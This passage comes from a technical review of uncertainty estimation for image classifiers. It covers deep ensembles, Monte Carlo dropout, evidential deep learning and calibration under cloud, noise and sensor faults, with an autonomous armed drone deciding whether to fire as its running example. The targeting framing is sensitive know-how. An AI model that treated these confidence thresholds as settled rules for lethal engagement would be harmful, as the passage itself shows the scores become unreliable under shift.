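Networks can also disagree less as they get larger. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, averaged the predictions within each group and measured the disagreement between groups. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, their averages converged and the disagreement shrank, even on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. Disagreement also became less useful for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. Kirsch suggests that a wide network behaves like such a group because it averages over many internal parts. In ensembles trained on digits, wider members disagreed less on both digits and pictures of clothing, while their accuracy stayed about the same.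 However, their disagreement separated digits from clothing slightly better. A maximum disagreement that engineers set for the drone's current networks could therefore be far too high after an upgrade to larger ones, even if the larger ones rank images just as well.

Other work defends ensembles as a form of Bayesian inference, which averages over all the models that are plausible given the data. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues that ensembles do this averaging exactly if the data determine the prior, the starting distribution over models. This gives the averaging a stronger theoretical justification, but a prior derived from desert photographs may not include models that behave differently in snow.

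The most detailed account of what the disagreement contains comes from Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. They take a frequentist view, which asks how much a prediction would vary if engineers repeated the whole process of collecting data and training. To imitate new data collection, they gave the training examples random weights, and they trained a complete ensemble on each reweighted set. This allowed them to divide the mutual information into two parts:

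$$I = I_{\text{resampling}} + I_{\text{seeds}}.$$

The first part comes from differences in the data, and the second from random starting weights and training order. An ordinary ensemble varies only the starting weights and training order, so it can capture only the second part.

On four datasets (two of everyday photographs, one of skin lesions and one of news articles), the uncertainty from the data was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the uncertainty from training randomness, $I_{\text{seeds}}$. The disagreement in an ordinary ensemble was 83% to 94% as large as $I_{\text{seeds}}$ and ranked the test examples similarly. Ensembles thus captured the larger part of the uncertainty, which came from training randomness, but missed the part that came from the data.

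Jain and Bates also prove that their total approaches the Bayesian mutual information as data grows. The proof assumes that some setting of the weights gives the true class probabilities, which they call tenuous for deep networks. Their four tasks did not include shifted data. They suggest that training more members may reduce uncertainty more effectively than collecting more data. But their reweighting simulates only more data of the same kind, so neither part of the total necessarily reflects a lack of snowy images.

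The dispute may come partly from the choice of test. The shifted images Abe and colleagues used all showed known classes, whereas the letters and house numbers did not belong to any of them. The evidence that disagreement helps is stronger for unknown objects than for known objects in bad conditions. An ensemble might therefore make the drone hold fire at a combine harvester but still be too confident about a truck in fog.

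### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique in which the software switches off randomly chosen units, the network's internal computing elements, at each training step. It discourages the network from memorising its training data. Engineers normally disable it once training is over. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. The network classifies the same image $R$ times, with a new random selection of units off each time, and the software averages the results:

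$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} p_k(x, \hat\omega_r),$$

where $\hat\omega_r$ is the set of weights left active in run $r$. The entropy split works as it does for an ensemble, with runs in place of members. Any network that engineers trained with dropout can produce these estimates without retraining.

In the Bayesian reading, each run is a draw from a distribution over possible networks. Ideally this would be the posterior, the probability of each setting of the weights given the training data, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. Gal and Ghahramani replace it with a simpler distribution in which random columns of the weight matrices are set to zero. They show that ordinary dropout training, with a penalty on large weights, minimises the mismatch between this distribution and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities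 to whole functions.

"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) tested Monte Carlo dropout on measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide over Hawaii. Far beyond the dates in the training data, the network predicted a senseless value with no sign of uncertainty when dropout was disabled. With dropout left on, its prediction was still senseless, but the predictions varied widely between runs, indicating high uncertainty.

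Critics object that the engineer largely determines this spread by choosing the dropout rate, the probability that a unit is off. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked this out for a network that adds up $W$ weights to predict one number. If $r$ is now the dropout rate and $\bar y$ the average of the training values, the variance of the output after training is

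$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{W\,r(1-r)\,\bar y^{\,2}}{\bigl(W(1-r)+r\bigr)^2}.$$

The formula does not include the number of training examples or the amount of noise in them. For 500 weights and an average of 10, the variance is 0.05 at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 0.20 at a rate of 0.5. Adding a million examples with the same average would change neither figure, although epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate.

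Small networks with several layers behaved similarly in their experiments. When one was trained to predict a noisy constant, it stored the value in a term that dropout does not affect, so the spread vanished. The drone's network is far more complex, and its spread will vary from image to image. The formula shows only that the spread need not reflect the amount of evidence.

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues go further in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021), calling the method essentially non-Bayesian. Dropout either keeps each weight at its fitted value or sets it to zero, so a model with ten weights can produce only 1,024 functions. In their example, the true function was not among these, so it received zero probability. This is a severe standard, since a five-member ensemble is also a finite set that will almost never include the true function. Their stronger point is that the method's design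 determines the pattern of possible functions, which would look much the same even if the true posterior had a completely different shape.

The dropout rate can determine whether the drone fires. Suppose that at a low rate, half the runs give a margin of 3 in favour of "military" and half give 5. The scores are 0.953 and 0.993, the average is 0.97, and the drone fires. If a higher rate spreads the margins to 1 and 7, the scores are 0.731 and 0.999, the average is 0.87, and the drone does not fire. The image, the training data and the average margin are the same in both cases.

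Engineers usually choose the dropout rate by its results on familiar data. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) reports that a rate of 0.1 worked best on CIFAR-10 but performed badly on ImageNet, where it used 0.05 instead. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) tried a grid of settings and kept a rate of 12.5% because it gave the highest accuracy. A rate chosen this way for the drone would be tuned to clear weather, much like a fixed temperature-scaling parameter.

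Dropout runs also share one set of trained weights, so they tend to resemble one another more than separately trained networks do. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested both methods on a mix of digits and letters. Dropout gave some letters very high confidence scores, and its accuracy was low even among its most confident answers. Ensembles did much better.

### The cost on board

A drone must make these calculations on a small processor with limited power. Each ensemble member needs its own run and its own copy of the weights, as *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) notes in a study of industrial image recognition. Dropout stores only one network but often needs more runs. Suppose that one network takes 20 milliseconds per image and 100 megabytes of memory, and that the processor handles one run at a time:

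| Method | Runs per image | Time | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 20 ms | 100 MB |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 100 ms | 500 MB |
| Dropout with 30 runs | 30 | 600 ms | 100 MB |

A vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second moves 9 metres in 600 milliseconds. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the runs can be done in parallel, so that Monte Carlo dropout takes no longer than a single run. That requires spare computing capacity, which a small drone may not have.

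The drone can save some computation without changing its decisions by stopping the ensemble as soon as no class can still reach an average probability of 0.95. For example, if the first of five members gives probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, the other four cannot raise either class's average to 0.95, so the drone can abstain after one run. It still has to run all five members on images where it engages.

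Other ways of reducing computation also remove some of the variation between answers. If engineers use dropout only in the last layers, the drone can run the earlier layers once and repeat only the last ones. The runs then share whatever the early layers extracted from the foggy picture, including any mistakes. In *VOLTA*, Ray and Srivastava (2026) review earlier work and describe Masksembles, which switches units off in a few fixed patterns, as a compromise between ensembles and dropout in computation and reliability. Abe and colleagues tested dropout and two designs whose members share most of their weights. None of the three was more robust to shift than single networks that performed equally well on the original images.

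Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest distillation when memory is limited: engineers train one small network to reproduce the ensemble's average. The drone then needs only one run, but if the small network learns just the average, it cannot distinguish the first two cases in the table of five-member scores. There is also no guarantee that it will imitate the ensemble on images unlike those used for distillation.

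A single larger network has the same drawback, since it provides no second prediction to compare with the first. Kirsch tried to extract an ensemble from existing image classifiers by treating their predictions for different parts of an image as separate members. For one family of networks, the resulting disagreement identified likely errors better than the original network's entropy did, but the calibration error was worse throughout. Evidential models, by contrast, learn to output an estimate of their own epistemic uncertainty in a single run.

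## Evidential deep learning: uncertainty from a single pass

An evidential network estimates its uncertainty in one pass with one set of weights, so it needs only a fifth of the time and memory of an ensemble of five. This makes the method suitable for weapons with little computing power. Engineers can convert an existing design by changing its last layer and training loss.

*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced the version for classifiers. Kaplan worked at the US Army Research Lab. *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from the UK-US defence research programme DAIS, recommends the method for target classification. With it, a system can alert commanders when conditions have changed too much since training for its answers to be reliable. The programme had tested its methods only on simulated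 and academic data.

### From evidence to a distribution

An ordinary classifier outputs one set of class probabilities. An evidential network outputs a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, and the width of that distribution represents epistemic uncertainty. In place of softmax, the last layer uses a function that never returns a negative number, such as ReLU, which leaves positive values alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result for class $k$ is its evidence $e_k$. Adding 1 gives the parameters $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$ of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. From these parameters the software computes

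$$S=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k, \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S},$$

where $S$ is the total strength, $\hat p_k$ the expected probability of class $k$ and $u$ the uncertainty. With no evidence at all, $u$ is 1 and the Dirichlet distribution is flat, so every set of probabilities is equally likely. More evidence makes the distribution narrower. Here are some invented outputs for the drone's four classes:

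| Evidence for tank, carrier, truck, civilian | Strength | Highest probability | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 49, 49, 49, 49 | 200 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 6, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 76, 0, 0, 0 | 80 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

A softmax score could not distinguish the first two cases. In the first, the network has no evidence about the object, which may be a combine harvester. In the second, it has plenty of evidence, but the image fits all four classes equally well. A score of 0.95 requires 56 units of evidence if all of it favours one class.

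Sensoy and colleagues tried three training losses and preferred the squared error averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. With $y_k$ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, the loss for one image is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(y_k-\hat p_k)^2 + \frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}\right].$$

The first term of the loss penalises wrong probabilities and the second penalises a wide distribution. A further penalty on evidence for wrong classes was intended to shrink the total evidence towards zero for images the network could not classify. In one demonstration, a handwritten 1 was gradually rotated. An ordinary network classified it as a 2 at 60 to 100 degrees and as a 5 at 110 to 130 degrees, with high scores. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply from about 50 degrees of rotation.

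### An optimum that ignores the amount of data

Epistemic uncertainty about familiar kinds of image should fall as training data accumulate. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that the common evidential losses do not produce this behaviour. Several of these losses turn out to be equivalent to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim q}\bigl[-\log \pi_y\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,\text{flat Dirichlet}\bigr),$$

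where $q$ is the network's distribution for the image, $\pi$ a set of class probabilities drawn from it, and $y$ the true class. The KL divergence measures how far $q$ is from the flat distribution, and engineers choose the weight $\lambda$ before training.

Averaging the loss over the labels that such an image could have, and writing $\nu = 1/\lambda$, gives

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim q}\Bigl[\log q(\pi) - \nu\sum_{k} p(k\mid x)\log \pi_k\Bigr] + \text{constant}.$$

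This is smallest when $q(\pi)$ is proportional to $\prod_k \pi_k^{\nu p(k\mid x)}$, which is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters

$$\alpha_k = 1 + \nu\,p(k\mid x).$$

This is the main case of their Theorem 5.1, and it does not depend on the number of training images. With four classes and $\nu = 10$, the total strength is 14 and the uncertainty is 4/14, or 0.29, whether the network was trained on a thousand images or a million. The uncertainty is also the same for every familiar image. A vehicle that is certainly a tank gets parameters of 11, 1, 1 and 1, and one that is equally likely to be a tank or an armoured carrier gets 6, 6, 1 and 1, which also add up to 14.

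Bayesian inference avoids this problem. To estimate how often a coin lands heads, it starts with a flat prior and adds one to a parameter for each toss, so the distribution keeps narrowing. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) point out that a Bayesian posterior also minimises an expected loss plus a KL penalty. But Bayesian inference applies the penalty once, however many tosses there are, whereas evidential training adds it for every training image, so the pull towards the flat distribution grows in proportion to the amount of data.

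The choice of $\lambda$ also affects the confidence score. With $\nu = 10$, even an unmistakable tank scores only 11/14, or 0.79, so the drone never fires. Reaching the 0.95 threshold requires a $\nu$ of at least 56, and therefore a $\lambda$ of at most about 0.018. Engineers could enable or disable the weapon by changing $\lambda$ in training, even with the same images and threshold.

Shen and colleagues checked the theory by training evidential networks on datasets of different sizes. Test accuracy rose with more data, but the average epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. The networks' estimates of aleatoric uncertainty varied with $\lambda$, although aleatoric uncertainty should depend only on the images and their labels.

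The theorem describes the ideal result of training, with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the minimum. For squared error with the same penalty, the ideal distribution is also fixed in advance, but it has no simple formula. The original penalty of Sensoy and colleagues instead exempts evidence for the correct class. If an image's class is certain, their loss keeps falling as that evidence grows, so the ideal uncertainty is zero, again regardless of the amount of training data.

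The theorem does not determine the result for inputs unlike the training data, because the loss sets a target only for the kinds of image used in training. When the drone sees a combine harvester or a truck in thick fog, the total evidence depends on how the network extrapolates. It may drop towards zero, and the drone abstains, or it may stay high. Some versions also train on unfamiliar images with a target of no evidence, but engineers can only include the unfamiliar objects they think of. Shen and colleagues found no clear advantage from this extra training.

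### What labels cannot teach

Bengs and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the training data. Labels indicate which class each image belongs to and, taken together, how often each class occurs, but they don't indicate how uncertain a network should be about those frequencies.

Without a penalty, minimizing the losses leads to false certainty. Suppose a coin lands heads seven times in ten. The squared-error loss is lowest when the expected probability of heads is 0.7 and the distribution has no width, which requires infinite evidence. The optimum is the same after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses. Shen and colleagues found that some of the 2022 proofs wrongly took the entropy of an infinitely sharp distribution to be 0 instead of minus infinity. The error does not affect the coin example, because its loss has no entropy term.

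In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), Bengs and colleagues asked whether a loss could reward the right distribution over probabilities, as the Brier score rewards the right probabilities. They showed that existing evidential losses do not. For example, one network might put all its weight on a 0.7 probability of "military", while another splits its weight equally between 0.4 and 1. Both imply that 70% of such vehicles are military, so a loss computed from one label per image provides no basis for preferring the distribution that better reflects the network's epistemic uncertainty.

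Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, take the same frequentist view as Jain and Bates. They compare an evidential network's uncertainty with the spread of an ordinary network's predictions when it is retrained on new training sets of the same size. They measured this spread with 100 new training sets in a simulation with one input, two classes and 100 to 1,000 training examples. The evidential network's 95% intervals almost vanished without a penalty. Adding one widened them, but they were still far from the true spread, especially in the half of the input range that had no training data. Varying $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5 did not noticeably improve the match.

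They describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training data. The size of this budget depends on $\lambda$, so an image's uncertainty can be meaningful only in comparison with that of other images. Suppose the drone also holds fire whenever $u$ exceeds 0.10. Under Shen and colleagues' formula, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 gives every familiar image an uncertainty of 0.29, and the drone never fires. A $\lambda$ of 0.01 gives 0.04, and the rule never stops the drone from firing on a familiar image. Engineers could tune the limit on test images, but it would then be fitted only to known conditions.

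### Images from which the network does not learn

Evidential networks can also be much less accurate than ordinary ones. Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, found that one cause is the requirement that evidence cannot be negative. Training adjusts a network's weights according to the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in them. If ReLU sets all of an image's outputs to zero, small changes in the weights leave the evidence at zero, so the gradient is also zero and the network learns nothing from the image. With smoother functions, the gradient shrinks towards zero as the evidence does. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) reports the same problem in evidential models that predict numbers.

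Pandey and Yu trained a small evidential network on four handwritten digits. It classified two correctly but assigned zero evidence to the other two and stopped improving, while an ordinary network soon learned all four. On CIFAR-100, an evidential network with ReLU and the squared-error loss reached 36% accuracy, almost 40 percentage points below a softmax network. If engineers add a few snowy images to the drone's training set, the network may assign them zero evidence and so learn nothing from them.

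One repair adds a reward for evidence supporting the correct class, weighted by $u$ so that the reward is strongest when there is no evidence. On CIFAR-100, with a strong penalty on wrong-class evidence, ReLU left all 50,000 training images with almost no evidence. An exponential function left 97% of them with almost none, and adding the repair reduced this to 0.06%. With the squared-error loss, the repair raised accuracy from 43% to 76%. With a logarithmic loss, the exponential function reached 76% without the repair, so engineers can avoid much of the damage by choosing a different function and loss.

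The penalty on wrong-class evidence remains hard to set. A follow-up paper, *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025), found that without the penalty, a network was highly confident about nearly all CIFAR-100 test images, including those it got wrong. A strong penalty pushed many training images towards zero evidence and reduced accuracy. At one strong setting, the unrepaired network had an ECE of only 1.6% but an accuracy of 34.3%, because it gave nearly equal probabilities to all classes for many images. With the repair, accuracy was about 70%, but the ECE was 26.4% because the confidence scores were far too low. A drone relying on such scores would hold fire on many targets it had classified correctly. The repair restores learning but not calibration, which Pandey and colleagues leave to future work. It also does not make the uncertainty depend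 on the amount of data.

### Evidence as an alarm for unfamiliar inputs

Defenders of the method make a more modest claim for it. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, concluded that in models that predict numbers, the method is a heuristic rather than an exact measure of uncertainty. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, use it as a heuristic when predicting clicks on search results. They show that training could in theory make their model's distributions infinitely sharp, but in their experiments the model still captured uncertainty about unseen data.

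A heuristic could be enough for the drone if unfamiliar objects reliably get higher uncertainty than familiar ones. Pandey and Yu tested networks trained on CIFAR-100 on photographs of house numbers. The evidential network with the exponential function gave an average uncertainty of 0.77 for house numbers and 0.32 for familiar images. A randomly chosen house number got higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar image 88% of the time. But the highest softmax probability of an ordinary network separated the two almost as well, at 87%, and the evidential network with ReLU reached only 74%.

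Shen and colleagues interpret evidential networks as out-of-distribution detectors, because training raises total evidence on familiar images and, in some versions, lowers it on unfamiliar ones. In their CIFAR-10 tests, detection improved as they reduced $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.0001. At $\lambda = 0.0001$, their formula gives every familiar image an uncertainty of 0.0004 in a four-class network. The best setting for detection therefore produces uncertainty values that imply near-perfect knowledge, regardless of what the network has learned.

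Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, try to stop networks from assigning large amounts of evidence to unfamiliar images. They argue that the original penalty lets evidence for the correct class grow without limit, so networks learn to amplify their internal features and can then assign a lot of evidence to an unfamiliar image with strong features. Their version penalises evidence for all classes. Its last layer also compares only the direction of an image's features with a learned prototype for each class, which caps the evidence.

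The networks were trained on CIFAR-10 or on microscope images of blood cells, then tested on other kinds of image. The table gives the chance that a network was more uncertain about a random unfamiliar image than about a random familiar one; guessing would give 50%.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Softmax | Ensemble of five | Original evidential | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 84% | 87% | 80% | 94% |
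| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 73% | 84% | 83% | 88% |
| Blood cells | Colorectal tissue | 45% | 44% | 31% | 72% |
| Blood cells | Abdominal scans | 30% | 51% | 15% | 77% |

The original method usually assigned lower uncertainty to abdominal scans than to the blood cells it had been trained to classify. If a drone relied on this method, its uncertainty estimate could fall when it encountered an unknown object. The variational version performed best in all four tests, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the networks it was compared with were weak. The original evidential network classified only 82% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, whereas Pandey and colleagues reached 95% with the same basic design but a different evidential function and loss.

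The objection about the amount of data also applies to the variational version. Shen and colleagues' theorem covers its loss, which is the squared error plus a penalty on the whole distribution. Tang and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. With the same weight and the drone's four classes, the loss is lowest when an unmistakable tank gets about one unit of evidence. The tank's score is then about 0.4 and its uncertainty about 0.8, however many tanks are in the training data. These values may still rank images well, but a threshold of 0.95 would make no sense for them.

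### Learning the spread from other networks

Shen and colleagues attribute the underlying problem to using a single trained network, which contains no information about how its predictions would change if it were trained on different data. They instead train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the distribution of their predictions. The extra computation happens before deployment, so the drone still needs only one run per image.

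This addresses the objection about the amount of data, because networks trained on larger datasets agree more closely, and the learned uncertainty fell in experiments as data increased. The evidential network also now learns from many sets of probabilities for each image, which provide the information Bengs and colleagues found missing from labels. The target resembles the standard that Jürgens and colleagues proposed, with subsets in place of newly collected data. In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this method was among the best evidential methods at detecting unfamiliar images and identifying wrong answers, with the clearest advantage on CIFAR-100.

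The resulting network also preserves the disagreement among the ensemble's members, which is lost when a network is trained to match only their average. However, it reproduces the errors that the members share, and it learns their disagreement only on the training images, so it has to extrapolate that disagreement in fog.

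## Measured calibration as weather, noise and sensor faults worsen

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues made the first large comparison of confidence scores on degraded images. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then tested both on 80 degraded versions of the test images, covering 16 kinds of artificial damage at five severity grades. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the damage increased, whichever method produced the scores. The table gives the ECE on the median version and the level that the worst quarter of versions exceeded:

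| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter above | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout in the last layer only | 13.6% | 29.2% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Dropout throughout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

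Ensembles held up best on heavily damaged images. Temperature scaling was good enough only near the training data. On the best-calibrated quarter of CIFAR-10 versions, its ECE was at most 2.2%, slightly better than the ensemble's 3.1%. The ensembles in the table had ten members, but five gave most of the benefit, and increasing the number to 50 added little. These figures average over all scores, so they do not give the error rate among answers above the drone's threshold of 0.95.

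Doubling the width of the single network did not improve its accuracy or calibration under medium or strong damage, but Abe and colleagues later found that a network four times as wide matched an ensemble of four. The tests differed in the amount of extra width and in the kind of shift, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

The ranking of methods did not hold for every kind of data. When Ovadia and colleagues replaced random entries in records of online advertisements, the median ECE was 10.0% for the ensemble, 9.7% for a single network and 11.3% for a single network with temperature scaling. On rotated and displaced digits, variational inference, which learns a range of values for each weight, was the most robust method, but they found it hard to get working on ImageNet.

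### Overhead images under cloud, noise and blur

Overhead images are closer to what the drone sees. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, on four collections of overhead scenes with 10 to 45 classes. Eight encoders had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven had learned from everyday photographs, and the last was a baseline with untrained filters. The researchers left each encoder unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its features for each collection, which is the usual way to apply such models.

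They then damaged the test images in three ways, each at five severity grades. Artificial cloud and its shadow covered about 20% of the pixels at grade 1 and the whole image at grade 5. Sensor noise combined random variation in the light reaching each pixel with errors in reading it out. Motion blur smeared the image sideways over 3 to 21 pixels, in pictures 224 pixels wide. The accuracies below are averages over all 16 encoders:

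| Condition | Accuracy | ECE, satellite-trained | ECE, photograph-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 84% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Cloud, grade 3 | 34% | 40% | 24% |
| Cloud, grade 5 | 15% | 56% | 39% |
| Noise, grade 3 | 15% | 69% | 43% |
| Noise, grade 5 | 8% | 74% | 55% |
| Blur, grade 3 | 66% | 17% | 7% |
| Blur, grade 5 | 47% | 33% | 19% |

Almost all of this error was overconfidence, so the average score was approximately the average accuracy plus the average ECE. That gives about 0.87 on clear images, 0.69 at cloud grade 3 and 0.65 at grade 5. Between grades 3 and 5, the score barely fell while accuracy dropped by more than half. The ground is almost invisible at grade 5 and no classifier could do well, but a calibrated one would report scores of about 0.15.

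Training on satellite images did not improve accuracy, and it increased overconfidence in all 15 combinations of damage and grade. Some encoders had also received extra colour bands, so Lehmann and colleagues checked the two collections where every encoder received the same three colours. The gap was slightly larger there at cloud grade 3, with an ECE of 44% for encoders trained on satellite images and 25% for the others.

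Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clear images per collection, made no useful difference to calibration. At cloud grade 3, ECE rose from 40.0% to 40.3% in the satellite-trained group and from 24.1% to 25.1% in the other group.

Ensembles of five lowered the ECE slightly at the same grade. Individual encoder results imply an average reduction of about four percentage points for the satellite-trained group and less than one for the photograph-trained group. For the Prithvi encoder, the ensemble lowered the ECE by 2.6 points at grade 3 but raised it by 2.7 at grade 5.

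This is a weak test of ensembling because the five members shared one encoder and differed only in their linear classifiers. Training a linear classifier also has essentially one best solution, so the members were unlikely to differ much. In the 2019 comparison, where the ensembles consisted of whole networks, dropout in the last layer alone also gave no improvement on CIFAR-10. The results from overhead images therefore do not show that an ensemble of whole networks would fail under cloud.

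Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian-process classifier, which outputs a range of plausible logits, reduced overconfidence more. Under heavy cloud, it roughly halved overconfidence at similar accuracy. On clear images, however, its ECE was 10.8%, three times that of the linear classifier. It was also hard to train, and the first configuration gave unstable results for several encoders.

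**Choosing a model on clear images.** A buyer might hope that the model with the best calibration in clear weather will also be the best in cloud. Lehmann and colleagues tested this with Kendall's $\tau$, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Calibration on clear images barely predicted how the 16 encoders ranked on calibration at cloud grade 3. The $\tau$ between the two rankings was 0.07, which corresponds to about 64 of the 120 pairs in the same order and 56 reversed. Clear-weather accuracy predicted calibration under cloud somewhat better ($\tau$ = 0.27). Calibration at grade 3 predicted calibration at grade 5 well ($\tau$ = 0.72), so a test in moderate cloud would be far more informative for a buyer than a test in clear air. With only 16 encoders, each of these values is imprecise,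 but the decline with severity appeared for all three kinds of damage.

Each model also abstained on the 10% of images with the lowest scores. On clear images, this raised accuracy on the remaining 90%. The gain shrank to zero as the damage grew, and accuracy fell slightly for a few of the most overconfident models.

Part of this decline in the gain from abstaining follows from the model's lower accuracy. If a model is right on 15% of images and abstains on 10% of them, all of which it would have got wrong, its accuracy rises only to 15/90, or 16.7%. On clear images, abstaining on 10%, again all errors, would raise accuracy from 84% to 93%. A smaller gain therefore does not by itself show that the scores have stopped separating right answers from wrong ones.

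A measure that covers every possible threshold gives a fuller picture. It is the excess area under the risk-coverage curve, meaning the area between a model's curve and the ideal one. The average was 0.038 on clear images, 0.187 at cloud grade 3 and 0.201 at grade 5. For a model with accuracy $a$ whose scores are random, the expected excess area is

$$-a\ln a,$$

or about 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28 at the three average accuracies. By this rough calculation, the scores covered at most three quarters of the distance from random to ideal on clear images, half at grade 3 and under a third at grade 5. So they kept some value for sorting answers, much less than before, and a model that is wrong 85% of the time needs far better sorting than that.

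Confident errors are the most harmful. Across the three kinds of damage, about 10% of test images got a wrong answer with a score above 0.9 and had features that had moved further than the median. The share was 14% for the satellite-trained encoders and 6% for the others. Abstaining on the images with the lowest scores removes none of these errors.

The clouds were computer-generated, and the researchers tuned their opacity to each collection of images and the noise to each type of sensor. Grade 3 therefore doesn't represent a fixed physical amount of cloud or noise, and the table cannot show that noise is generally worse than cloud. The networks also classified types of scene, whereas a drone must recognise a vehicle, which a small cloud could hide completely.

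*Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) examined networks that label every pixel of a satellite image using both optical and radar data. Some of the strongest models were overconfident in cloudy regions, but the paper's own model, designed to respond to discrepancies between the two sensors, stayed close to calibrated there.

Freezing the encoders may have worsened calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned large pretrained models on each task instead of freezing them, and these were consistently better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, both in the original conditions and after natural shifts. Ensembles of whole networks improved calibration further with every correction method they tested. The best results came from recalibrating each member before averaging, without the unrelated extra images that had helped single models. Their tests included no artificial damage as severe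 as grade 5 cloud, so the two studies do not contradict each other. For the drone, they suggest fine-tuning the whole network and running an ensemble if the processor allows it.

### Vehicle detectors in snow and with faulty lidar

A classifier receives a picture and names it, while a detector must also find the objects. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested their two detectors for self-driving cars on city scenes with artificial weather and sensor faults at three severity grades. They measured a version of the ECE that counts a detection as right if it matches a real object. The corrections in the table use separate settings for each class, fitted on normal data:

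| Detector and conditions | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, normal | 8.6% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Camera, degraded | 13.0% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Lidar, normal | 15.5% | 7.8% | 2.3% |
| Lidar, degraded | 22.5% | 13.4% | 7.0% |

Platt scaling calibrated the lidar detector very well in normal conditions, but the remaining calibration error tripled when conditions got worse. Scaling was still much better than no correction, so recalibration failed less completely here than it did on cloudy overhead images.

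Calibration error depended heavily on the kind of fault. With temperature scaling, the lidar detector's error was 16.4% when the data were spatially misaligned, 15.6% when some laser beams were missing, 14.5% in snow and 10.6% when the set of measured points was thinned out. A sensor fault could therefore harm the scores as much as bad weather. For the camera, the worst of the five conditions was increased brightness, at 11.8%, ahead of darkness and snow, so tests limited to poor visibility would have missed it.

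These numbers may overstate how well calibrated the detector is, for two reasons. The measure counts only objects that the detector reports, so a vehicle it misses in snow does not affect the result. The evaluators also averaged over minimum scores from 0.05 to 0.60, most of which are far below the level at which the drone would fire.

Ensembles did not show their usual advantage in normal conditions. With six members, the camera detector's error was 9.1%, against 8.6% for one uncorrected network, and its detection accuracy also fell. Combining the six networks' outputs requires matching the boxes that describe the same object, and in crowded streets the matching software often merged boxes from neighbouring objects. Gains measured on single centred objects may therefore not carry over to a column of closely parked vehicles. Beemelmanns and colleagues did not report results for ensembles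 or dropout in degraded conditions.

Ensembles do better on radar. *Von Mises-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (Kulkarni and Reddy, 2026) compares an ensemble with an evidential network for estimating the direction of vehicles. The ensemble's uncertainty was lower in normal conditions and reacted more strongly to severe disturbances. The evidential network's uncertainty varied more smoothly and ranked cases slightly better.

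### Real camera settings, new places and new terrain

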